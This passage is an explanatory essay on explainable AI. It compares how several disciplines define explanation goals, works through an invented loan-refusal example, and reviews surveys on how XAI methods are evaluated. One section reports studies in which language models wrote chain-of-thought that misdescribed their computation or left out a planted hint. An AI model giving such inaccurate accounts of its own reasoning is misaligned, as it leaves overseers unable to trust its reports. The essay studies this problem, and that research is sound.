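# Explainable AI across disciplines: from abstract goals to tasks that can be tested

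## Explanations of AI systems and what is expected of them

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to give people usable information about how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. Early AI systems needed little of this research. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype that diagnosed blood infections, followed rules its developers had written by hand, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Most AI systems are now built with machine learning. A training program adjusts a large collection of numbers until the system's outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes the rules down.

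People hope to get very different things from explanations. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed roughly 400 publications and found nine goals, including trustworthiness, fairness, privacy and reusing a model on a new problem. The goals also have different audiences. Fairness matters to regulators and to the people a decision affects, while reuse mostly concerns data scientists. Almost none of the papers fully agreed on what an explainable model should deliver. Such goals are usually called desiderata (singular desideratum), meaning things that a person or institution wants from an AI system or its explanations.

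### Why a learned model can be opaque

The developers of a neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units, design the training process and not the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Examining the units is of limited help because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A network may also learn a method that no person would have chosen. For example, a small network that did modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms, which researchers discovered only afterwards by studying it. Some image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

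A network's designers can record every weight at every step of training and still not understand how training produced the patterns the network encodes. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish this problem from not knowing what the patterns are. They attribute it to the dynamics of training, which depend sensitively on the starting weights and the data.

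A model can also be opaque simply because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that people call a model a "black box" either for this reason or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow. Publishing a model would not make it less complicated.

### A loan refusal

Take an invented bank that scores loan applicants with this formula:

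score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in job − 2 × postcode risk

The inputs are standardised, so 0 is the average across applicants and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Postcode risk is a rating of the area where the applicant lives. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0. One applicant has the values below and scores −2.5, so the bank refuses them.

| Input | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution to the score |
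|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Debt | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Years in job | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Postcode risk | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total | | | −2.5 |

This model is interpretable because a person can follow its decision rule directly and redo the sum on paper. It can still be a black box to the applicant if the bank does not disclose the formula.

If the bank had used a large neural network, it would have needed a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced for a model that was not built to be readable. Rudin thinks this is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the model, and the bank would not need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the reader usually can't tell where.

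An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model produced them. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race, although both inputs correlate with race in her data. A simplified copy of the model could therefore predict nearly the same outcomes and explain them by race, a variable the original does not use. That copy would lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually did.

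The standard objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the premise that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Rudin calls the general trade-off a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns. Her best example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool in American courts that takes more than 130 factors. A three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as well. However, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models performed better, though by a limited margin.

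For something like a loan decision, then, the bank should probably try the readable model first. That advice doesn't help with a chatbot. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, accept that nobody knows how to build interpretable large language models and that post-hoc methods are often the only option.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, as in the last column of the loan table. For models that are not simple sums, Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. It then averages those movements over every possible order. For a linear model with independent inputs, each contribution equals the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average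 value. Since the averages here are zero, SHAP returns exactly +1, −3, +0.5 and −1. These numbers depend on the baseline. If the baseline were a person with a debt of −1 instead of 0, the applicant's debt would contribute −6.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without explaining the model's internal logic. For the refused applicant, cutting debt from 1 to 1/6 and leaving everything else unchanged gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the bank approves. Raising income from 0.5 to 1.75 would also work.

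Wachter and colleagues regard the smallest sufficient change as the ideal, but "smallest" needs a definition. As *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes, inputs on different scales are rarely comparable. Even in this simple example, the answer depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the sizes of the changes, the smallest option is to alter debt alone. If we use straight-line distance, the smallest option changes every input: debt falls by about 0.42, income rises by 0.28, postcode risk falls by 0.28 and years in job rises by 0.14. An applicant might reasonably find the first option more useful.

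Concept-based explanations describe a network's predictions in terms of ideas that people already have, rather than raw inputs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method in which an analyst collects photographs of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random photographs, then finds the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates the two sets. The analyst can then measure how sensitive a prediction is to that direction. *FastCAV* (2025), which computes such directions faster, found that "striped" influences the label "zebra" and "red" influences "fire-engine". The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to think of a concept before it can be tested.

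In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to avoid that dependence by reverse-engineering the network's internals. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. Researchers hope to learn how a model solves a whole class of problems, not just why it produced one output. The field is still far from most of its practical goals.

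Language models can write out their reasoning in words before answering, which is known as chain-of-thought. This text may be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, so it may not be the far easier form of explanation it appears to be. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of this. When researchers traced how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59, they found it combining ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table of approximate sums, but its written account described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. In another experiment, researchers planted an answer in the question. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned this hint only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

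How serious that is depends on what we expect of an explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that any explanation in words leaves out detail, and that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. This seems right, but an omission matters a good deal when the missing information decided the answer. Researchers often rely on chain-of-thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought make a central claim that depends on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation.

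### Why people want explanations, and why success is hard to measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that explaining a system that already predicts well is useful when the formal statement of the problem leaves out something people care about. Some systems, such as postal code sorters and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem so thoroughly that they trust the system without one.

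Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can quantify what an incomplete objective omits. One of their examples of incompleteness is safety, since no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Another is a system that optimises a proxy for the real goal, such as a clinical model that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.

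Their ethical example is fair loan approval, so it applies directly to the bank. Suppose the bank chose its four weights to predict repayment as accurately as possible. That objective doesn't include fairness, and the bank could not have listed in advance everything that would count as unfair. If postcode correlates with ethnicity in the bank's city, the model can disadvantage a minority and still predict repayment very well. Someone who sees that postcode risk has a weight of −1 can at least ask about it.

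The same gap makes it hard to tell whether an explanation has succeeded. If the bank could fully define fairness, it could test the model for fairness directly and would have less need for an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that researchers on fairness and privacy have made progress this way, using formal criteria that do not require interpretability. Without a full definition of the goal, there is no complete standard for judging the explanation either. Researchers then tend to replace the goal with a proxy, which is a measure or simplified task such as counting how few inputs a model uses, or they show that a system is useful in some application and infer that it must be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that both approaches rest on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

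A researcher can still check whether lawyers who read the explanations catch more discriminatory loan models than lawyers who see only the decisions, even without a complete theory of fairness. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested building collections of similar problems, and they sorted evaluations into three levels by how closely they involve real people and real tasks. The results of such a specific test are limited, because the lawyers might catch every fault the researcher planted but miss a kind of unfairness that nobody had thought to plant.

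### How much testing researchers do

To find out what the field does in practice, Moshkovitz and colleagues gathered 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They date the papers to 2023–2024, but their breakdown also includes one conference from 2025. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method. Only 11% gave a formal definition of the goal, and 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness.

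These figures are rough. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). An error rate of 12%, if it applied evenly to every question, would be as large as the 11% figures themselves, so their exact values are uncertain. The survey also recorded only what papers claimed and did not assess the quality of the work. However, a 12% error rate is too small to explain the gap between 77% and 11%. The same procedure also gave similar results for 2025 papers from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference, where just under 20% of the papers from each included user studies.

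Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, about 70% of them academics. Fifteen (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated correctness at all, and most of those eight assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. Yet about three quarters of the group said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had good experiences may have been more likely to respond. Even so, it is odd that so many found the methods helpful when so many did not know how to check the explanations. A feeling of having understood could explain part of this.

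*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI by searching a large publication database with a librarian's help. Only 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had done any.

The 0.7% figure is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues did not open the other 18,001 papers, so they counted a paper as having no user study if its abstract didn't mention one. Their search terms paired "user" or "human" with words like "evaluation", "test" and "feedback", but not with "study", so they would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study". Among the 237 relevant papers they did read, 54% had tested with people. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from top AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated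 with users. For the leading conferences, a share between a tenth and a fifth seems more believable than 0.7%.

Some of the tests that did take place were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers never reported how many people took part, and several used students as participants when the intended users were pilots or doctors. Many, according to Suh and colleagues, only asked participants to answer yes or no to whether they thought the method was explainable. The refused applicant could answer yes without knowing which debts to pay off.

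## How philosophy, machine learning, human-computer interaction and law define the goal

A philosopher, a machine-learning engineer, a lawyer and a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) would probably all support the refused applicant's request for an explanation from the bank. But they would want the bank to provide different things and would judge the result by different standards. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, note that many professions agree explainable AI matters, but few people check what the others mean by it.

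### Philosophy: laws, causes and contrasts

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the facts of the case. The bank's formula fits this account very well. The scoring rule and the approval threshold serve as the laws, the applicant's four values are the facts, and the refusal follows by arithmetic. In *What is Missing in XAI So Far?*, Schmid and Wrede (2022) think explainable AI began with much the same approach.

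But anyone who knows the score and the other three values can also deduce that the applicant's debt is 1, even though the score doesn't explain the debt. Philosophers usually make this point with a flagpole, whose height you can deduce from its shadow. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, reports that most researchers no longer accept the deductive model as a theory of everyday explanation.

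Causal accounts deal with the problem of direction. On the interventionist view, a cause is roughly something you could change to change the outcome. Paying off the debt would raise the score, but editing the score in the bank's records would not change the debt. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned this idea into a formal test, which Miller summarises in three conditions: the cause and the event both occurred; the event would not have occurred if the cause had taken some other value; and the cause includes nothing irrelevant.

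All four of the applicant's inputs pass this test. Either of the earlier changes to debt or income would have been enough on its own, and so would a postcode risk of −0.75 or a value of 3 for years in job. That last value is three standard deviations above average, so the applicant is unlikely to reach it, but the test doesn't take this into account.

So the applicant has four genuine causes and no obvious way to choose between them. Contrastive accounts offer a way by treating "why did this happen?" as "why did this happen rather than something else?" Philosophers call that alternative the foil. Suppose the applicant has a neighbour with average debt (0) and otherwise identical values, who scores 0.5 and gets a loan. A colleague with the applicant's income, debt and years in the job lives in an area with a postcode risk of −1, and also scores 0.5. The answer to "why me and not my neighbour?"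 is debt, while the answer to "why me and not my colleague?" is postcode. The applicant's feature attributions are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to choose which answer to give.

Contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued. Miller gives the example of a program that classifies insects and spiders. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled an image "beetle" rather than "spider", although flies and bees have six legs too. But people often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. If the bank reads "why was I refused?" as "why refused rather than not refused?", it has to list every cause, as it would for a plain question.

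Some philosophers doubt that explanation always works this way. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want an unbroken causal story. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks older theories could handle contrasts. The dispute probably matters little for a refused applicant, because they were presumably hoping for approval.

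In machine learning, as Rudin notes, "explanation" refers to how a model works, not how the world works. For example, "Debt lowered your score by 3" describes the bank's formula. It doesn't imply that debt makes people default, which could be false even if the formula uses debt exactly as stated.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) define explanations as the actual reasons for a decision and justifications as good reasons for it. They credit the philosopher Maya Krishnan with stressing that either can be given without the other.

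A second loan applicant shows how a justification can differ from an explanation. This person has a debt of 0.5, matches the first applicant in everything else, and scores −1. The bank could defend the refusal by pointing to above-average debt, a respectable reason for refusing a loan. But a person with the same debt, income and years in the job who lived in an area of average risk would score exactly 0 and get the loan. A letter that mentions only debt therefore gives a justification but leaves out part of the explanation, the postcode risk, which the bank might struggle to defend. Publishing the whole formula would fully explain the refusal but would not justify giving postcode risk a weight of −2.

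Justification also has more than one meaning. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a definition in which it explains why we should believe a prediction is correct. The applicant may want a different kind of justification, since they could accept that people in their area default more often and still think it wrong to refuse them for that reason.

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, focus on the bank employee instead. In their view, moral duties hold between people who can share reasons and imagine swapping places, as a loan officer and a loan applicant can. An employee who approves a model's recommendation without knowing the reasons behind it can only give "the AI said so" as a reason, and acts as an instrument of the system. On this account, an explanation succeeds if it lets the employee adopt the model's reasons as their own or reject them. This standard is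 demanding, and an explanation that misreported the model's reasons would not meet it.

### Machine learning: a property of the output

Machine-learning researchers usually begin with a method and ask what they can prove or compute about its output. For the loan, the method would typically produce the list of contributions in the earlier table, and one typical test would check whether they add up to the score, which they do. Other tests measure fidelity, meaning how closely a simple substitute matches the original model, or sensitivity, meaning how much the explanation shifts when the input changes slightly. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) describes both as formal stand-ins for the quality of an explanation. No applicant has to take part, so these tests need few resources and are easy to repeat.

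Their weakness is that an explanation can pass them with any of several baselines and give a different answer with each, as happened with the applicant's debt. Mittelstadt and colleagues give an example from image recognition. If a method compares each pixel with plain grey, grey areas appear to have no effect. If it compares the picture with a blurred copy, colour appears not to matter and fine texture seems to account for the whole result.

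Freiesleben and König add that researchers usually have no correct answer to compare an explanation with. They call some benchmarks advertising space because the researchers behind them define a desirable property, optimise a method for it, and then use the same property to score rival methods that were built for other purposes.

### Human-computer interaction and psychology: a change in the person

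Here the explanation succeeds if the applicant then knows, feels or can do something new. Miller's review did much to bring this approach into AI. He complains that most researchers in the field rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who built a model are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

Miller found that human explanations are contrastive, in the sense described above, and also selective and social. People pick one or two causes from many and favour abnormal ones. The applicant's debt is further from average than any of the other values and made the largest contribution, so the bank would pick debt on both counts. But explanations are also part of a conversation, in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes. The applicant knows about their own debt but may not know that the bank rates neighbourhoods,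 so the neighbourhood rating could well be more informative to them, even though it contributed less.

Miller also concludes that citing causes works better than citing probabilities. Most people told that "applicants with your profile often default" would want to know why.

Measuring an explanation's success by people's responses is difficult because people are easily satisfied. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, which found that people accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. An example would be a letter that says "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval". Schmid and Wrede add that people often fail to notice that they have not understood something, and that circular explanations are hard to spot. Asking the applicant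 whether the letter was clear is therefore a poor test of the explanation.

Miller and the philosophers disagree about persuasion. Miller suggests that if the aim is to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better than the true cause. Freiesleben and König regard using explanations to win trust as a category mistake, because an explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a system. They seem clearly right in the case of a bank, which would prefer that its applicants didn't complain. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can discourage someone from contesting a decision just by choosing which true explanation to give.

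Results in this field also vary a lot with the setting. In one study Pi cites, interactive explanations improved non-experts' understanding of algorithmic decisions. In another, they made the AI seem more useful but barely improved performance and possibly reinforced people's biases. Brand and Nannini note that paid volunteers in a laboratory face none of the pressures of a real workplace, such as a manager's demand that they process forty applications by lunchtime.

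### Law: reasons that someone can act on

A lawyer would ask what the applicant can do with the reasons. American credit law, as Pi notes, already entitles refused applicants to the main reasons for the refusal, which makes it possible to challenge the decision. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) sets two conditions for supporting a challenge with an explanation. The explanation must make claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are.

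The statement "your debt is one standard deviation above average" meets the first condition. If the bank had mixed up two customers' records and the applicant's debt was really 0, the corrected score would be 0.5, and the bank would have to approve the loan under its own rule. The applicant could instead accept every figure and argue that a lender should not use postcodes at all. To make that argument, they would have to know that the postcode rating exists, even though they could not realistically move house to get a loan.

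The best explanation for contesting a decision can differ from the best one for recourse, which means the actions a person could take to get a different decision. Freiesleben and König use age as an example. Advice on how to get approved should leave out age because nobody can become younger, but someone who suspects age discrimination needs an explanation that includes it.

The law also deals with responsibility. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. Its developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensors, and the passenger wants to hear that the car hit the wall to save a life. A court wants to establish who should pay for the wall. In the loan case, a court might need to know who decided to include the postcode rating and who approved it, and neither the formula nor any feature attribution contains that information.

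By this standard, an explanation could succeed without the applicant understanding the model, if someone acting for them could get the decision reviewed. How much the bank has to disclose is much less clear. Brand and Nannini complain that policies seldom define a sufficient explanation, which leaves companies free to offer a generic one.

### Four words with several meanings

The table gives a typical use of each word in each discipline. Individual writers differ, of course, and some of the categories overlap.

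| Word | Philosophy | Machine learning | HCI and psychology | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The actual reasons for a decision are open to inspection | A person can follow the model, its parts or its training procedure | Users can see how the system works, what data it uses and how uncertain it is | An outsider can check whether the system complies with the rules |
| Trust | An attitude that a system may or may not deserve | Confidence that the model will perform well | What users feel, or their willingness to rely on the system | Confidence that someone is accountable |
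| Fairness | Treatment that one could justify to the person affected | A statistic, such as the gap in approval rates between groups | Whether people believe the system treated them fairly | Compliance with laws against discrimination |
| Completeness | The whole causal chain | Every operation and parameter in the model | How widely a person's understanding applies | Enough reasons to contest the decision |

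The definition of completeness varies the most. According to *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of the field, revealing all of a neural network's operations and parameters explains it completely. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes HCI research that instead treats completeness as a quality of a person's understanding, which is more complete the more cases it covers. A bank that published every operation and all ten million parameters of its model would meet the first definition, even if an applicant still could not predict any of the model's other decisions.

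Researchers do not agree on the field's basic terms. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (2024) compares how two groups use "interpretable" and "explainable". The legal scholars Babic and Cohen call a model "interpretable" if it is readable by design, and use "explainable" for post-hoc methods. A group of computer scientists uses "interpretable machine learning" for post-hoc methods and "explainable AI" as the broader term. If a regulator who followed Babic and Cohen's definitions required lenders to use interpretable models, a bank's engineers who followed the computer scientists' definitions could attach a post-hoc method such as SHAP to a neural network and sincerely believe that they had complied.

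### Arguments about the confusion

Lipton objects that papers treat interpretability as a single technical property when it has no agreed meaning. He asks what people mean by trust when they claim that interpretability produces it. If trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and nobody needs to interpret the model. But accuracy on past data can be the wrong measure. One model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the records because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given those patients low priority.

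Lipton also doubts that simple kinds of model are automatically readable. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Its weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune problems, since the people most at risk may be the most likely to get vaccinated. Similarly, the bank's −2 for postcode risk might shrink or grow if the bank added another input.

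Doshi-Velez and Kim partly answer this, because their proposal to evaluate explanations on specific tasks doesn't require everyone to agree on what interpretability is. Lipton similarly advises researchers to state which meaning they intend and, for a post-hoc method, to name an objective and show evidence that the method achieves it. After listing seventeen terms that researchers use more or less interchangeably, Sokol and Flach define explainability as a process of reasoning about transparent information, in a given context and with given background knowledge, that leads to understanding. This definition is reasonable, but it mostly shifts the disagreement to what "understanding" means.

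Mittelstadt and colleagues object that most methods in the field build a simple approximation of a complex model, which researchers then call an explanation. They compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which works very well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows those limits can use Newtonian physics safely, but a refused applicant usually doesn't know the limits of the approximation.

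Suppose the bank replaced its formula with a neural network that also gives the applicant a score of −2.5. Near the applicant's current debt of 1, the score rises by 3 for each unit of debt paid off, just as before, but reducing debt below 0.5 doesn't change the score. An approximation fitted near the applicant would indicate that cutting debt to 1/6 is enough for approval. But the score would stop rising at −1, so the applicant would still be refused after paying off that much debt.

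Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations because one can compute them exactly from the model. The same three researchers had proposed these explanations in 2017, so they are not neutral. They admit that a single counterfactual may be irrelevant to what the applicant wanted to know. Freiesleben and König defend approximations up to a point. They argue that any explanation simple enough to read will omit something, and that a method that correctly describes one aspect of a model is not wrong for ignoring the others. That's fair, but such a method helps only a reader who knows which aspect it describes.

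Gilpin and colleagues call "explanation" a suitcase word, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings. They propose that designers specify what an explanation is for, who will read it, and what the system can report about itself. Each explanation would then have a label, similar to a nutrition label, rating its accuracy, depth, faithfulness and ease of interpretation.

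The idea is useful, but the paper's example of how to fill in the label is worrying. It proposes high faithfulness for developers and regulators, and low faithfulness for the people a decision affects, whose need it describes as confidence. The paper also warns against systems that win trust without deserving it. An unfaithful explanation that makes the applicant feel confident would win trust in that way.

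Freiesleben and König consider the worst of the field's eight misconceptions to be the belief that an explanation method needs no purpose. They anticipate the objection that science may pursue knowledge for its own sake, and reply that until explainability has an accepted definition, only a purpose connects a method to the real world. The purpose then determines how to test the method. For example, a debugging method should help developers find bugs.

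They don't conclude that every paper needs a study with human participants, which matters when reading surveys that count such studies. Deciding what qualifies as an explanation is conceptual work, and a method that estimates some quantity in a model can be compared with other methods that estimate it on speed and accuracy. But a claim that a method helps loan applicants does need to be tested with applicants.

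Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes furthest, arguing that people can achieve many of the goals without explanations. To find out whether the bank disadvantages a minority, an auditor could compare approval rates and repayment records across groups without looking inside the model. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) gives this view some support by listing aspects of fairness that no explanation of a model can address, including who was left out of the data, who holds power over whom, and how someone framed the problem.

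*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the best reply, pointing out that fairness metrics measure only attributes that somebody has thought to record. An auditor can't compare approval rates by ethnicity without knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which the bank may not have. If the model disadvantages a group that nobody thought to check, such as people who have recently moved house, the metric will not reveal it.

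Krishnan's argument is strong for goals about a system's overall record, such as accuracy or equal approval rates. It seems much weaker for contesting a single decision. The applicant could learn that the bank's approval rates are equal and still have no way to discover that the bank confused their debts with someone else's.

### A shared vocabulary or case-by-case translation

Nearly ten years after Lipton's paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still traces the field's problems to two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions, so researchers are evidently not close to agreeing on terms.

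Pinto and Paquette (2024) propose a common framework in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*. They think machine learning and HCI researchers often misunderstand each other because machine learning researchers care most about faithfulness and HCI researchers about intelligibility, meaning how well people can understand an explanation. They propose that a useful explanation needs a minimum amount of both. They also make plausibility a precondition of intelligibility. This is harder to accept, because an explanation such as "The model recognised this fish by the angler's fingers" is implausible but easy to understand. Pinto and Paquette themselves say that a faithful but implausible explanation can reveal a fault in the model, which requires someone to understand the explanation.

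Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, prefer to divide the field in two. One part would serve people and their values, and the other would help researchers question models, find bugs and extract knowledge. Developers of a debugging tool would then not have to show that it reassures loan applicants. However, explanations for loan applicants don't fit neatly into the first part, because an applicant who contests a decision is also questioning the model.

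In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote treats opacity in medicine as a problem only when it threatens particular purposes, such as getting a model to work on new patients or helping clinicians make good decisions with it. On this view, there is little to gain from defining transparency in general. A hospital or a bank can state what it needs to find out and check whether it has done so.

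This kind of translation is probably enough for a single project. If the bank's lawyer asks for transparency, the engineer can ask what the applicant should be able to do after reading the letter, and both can work with an answer such as "check whether we have their debts right". The case for shared terms is stronger when readers can't ask the writer what a word means, as with a statute, a procurement contract or a survey that counts how many papers tested "faithfulness". A regulation that uses the word "interpretable" therefore needs to define it.

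## Stating who wants what, and from which part of the system

A refused loan applicant, a loan officer and a bank regulator might all say that the bank's scoring system should be fair. The applicant may mean that nobody should be refused a loan because of where they live, while the regulator may be thinking of approval rates for different ethnic groups. The loan officer may only want two similar customers to get the same answer. An engineer can't test the system for fairness until somebody chooses one of these demands and writes it down.

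### Five classes of stakeholder

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) begins by sorting stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in an AI system, into five classes adapted from a list by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. It discusses two typical goals for each class.

| Class | In the loan case | Typical goals |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Loan officers who act on the score | Usability, well-judged trust |
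| Developers | Engineers who build the model | Checking that it works as intended, performance |
| Affected parties | Applicants | Fairness, ethical treatment |
| Deployers | Managers who decide to adopt the system | Acceptance by staff and customers, legal compliance |
| Regulators | Officials and lawmakers who set the rules | Trustworthiness, accountability |

"User" here means the loan officer, not the applicant. One person can belong to several classes, such as a loan officer who applies for a loan at their own bank. Langer and colleagues warn that the list comes mostly from computer science research and may leave people out.

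*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) instead divides people by expertise, into AI novices, data experts and AI experts. The applicant and the loan officer would probably both be novices, even though the officer may be able to overrule the score and the applicant can only complain about it. Expertise still matters within each class. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that many studies described their tasks poorly and tested too little with the intended users. They recommend reporting what participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis.

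### From an explanation method to a satisfied goal

In Langer and colleagues' model, an explanation method produces information, the information helps someone understand the system, and that understanding helps satisfy a desideratum. For the loan, SHAP might produce the list of four contributions. The applicant reads that debt took 3 points off the score, realises that nothing else mattered as much, and can then decide whether to pay some of it off.

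Context affects how well this works. A loan officer under time pressure may learn less from the same list than one with plenty of time. People also tend to want more understanding when the stakes are high or the outcome is bad. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanations changed how fair people considered a process, but only when the result violated their expectations. A bank that tested its letters only on approved applicants might therefore wrongly conclude that the letters made no difference.

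The model is most useful for finding out where an explanation failed. Suppose applicants read the letter and still don't know how much debt to pay off. They may have misunderstood the letter. It may have listed the contributions without the approval threshold, so they couldn't work out how far short they fell. Or the bank's method may be unable to produce the right information. Each problem needs a different fix, and the bank couldn't identify which one it had by asking applicants whether they liked the letter.

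The weak point is the claim that understanding is crucial for satisfying desiderata in general. An applicant could follow the instruction "reduce your debt to 1/6 and apply again" and get the loan without learning anything else about the system. Langer and colleagues could reply that this applicant understands one fact about it. But if that counts as understanding, a designer learns little from the claim.

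### Being fair and being able to tell

Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. Substantial satisfaction means the system has the desired property, such as fairness. Epistemic satisfaction means a particular person can tell whether, and to what extent, the system has it.

A bank could use a perfectly fair formula but keep it secret, so that applicants couldn't check it. Alternatively, an official could study a published formula and learn everything they needed to prove it was unfair, without making it any fairer.

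Langer and colleagues argue that explanations can help with the epistemic side of every desideratum but often can't deliver the substantial side. For autonomy, the two sides improve together, because a loan officer who understands the score better can decide more independently. Ethical compliance also requires somebody to use the new knowledge to change the system. So if a study shows that people can correctly identify the bank's formula as unfair, the explanation has succeeded, and the bank should work on the formula instead of the letter.

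Their treatment of trust is less convincing. They say that better understanding can reduce substantial satisfaction, because someone who learns when a system fails may trust it less. But they list the goal as calibrating *appropriate* trust, so by their own standard, losing trust in an unreliable system is an improvement.

### How much of this researchers had tested

Langer and colleagues searched for publications that presented explainability as a way to satisfy some desideratum. They found more than 100, covering 29 desiderata, and most only claimed a benefit. For trust, the most common desideratum, their table lists 67 sources that said explainability research could help without investigating whether it did, and 11 that investigated. Two of the 11 found evidence of an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. For fairness, 31 sources made the claim without investigating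 it and three investigated it.

These counts are rough, because Langer and colleagues mostly kept each paper's own label for its goal, regardless of how the paper used the word. They also used common sense to assign some goals to stakeholders when the papers didn't say whose they were. Still, six of the 11 results for the field's most commonly promised benefit were inconclusive, which is a poor record.

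### When goals conflict

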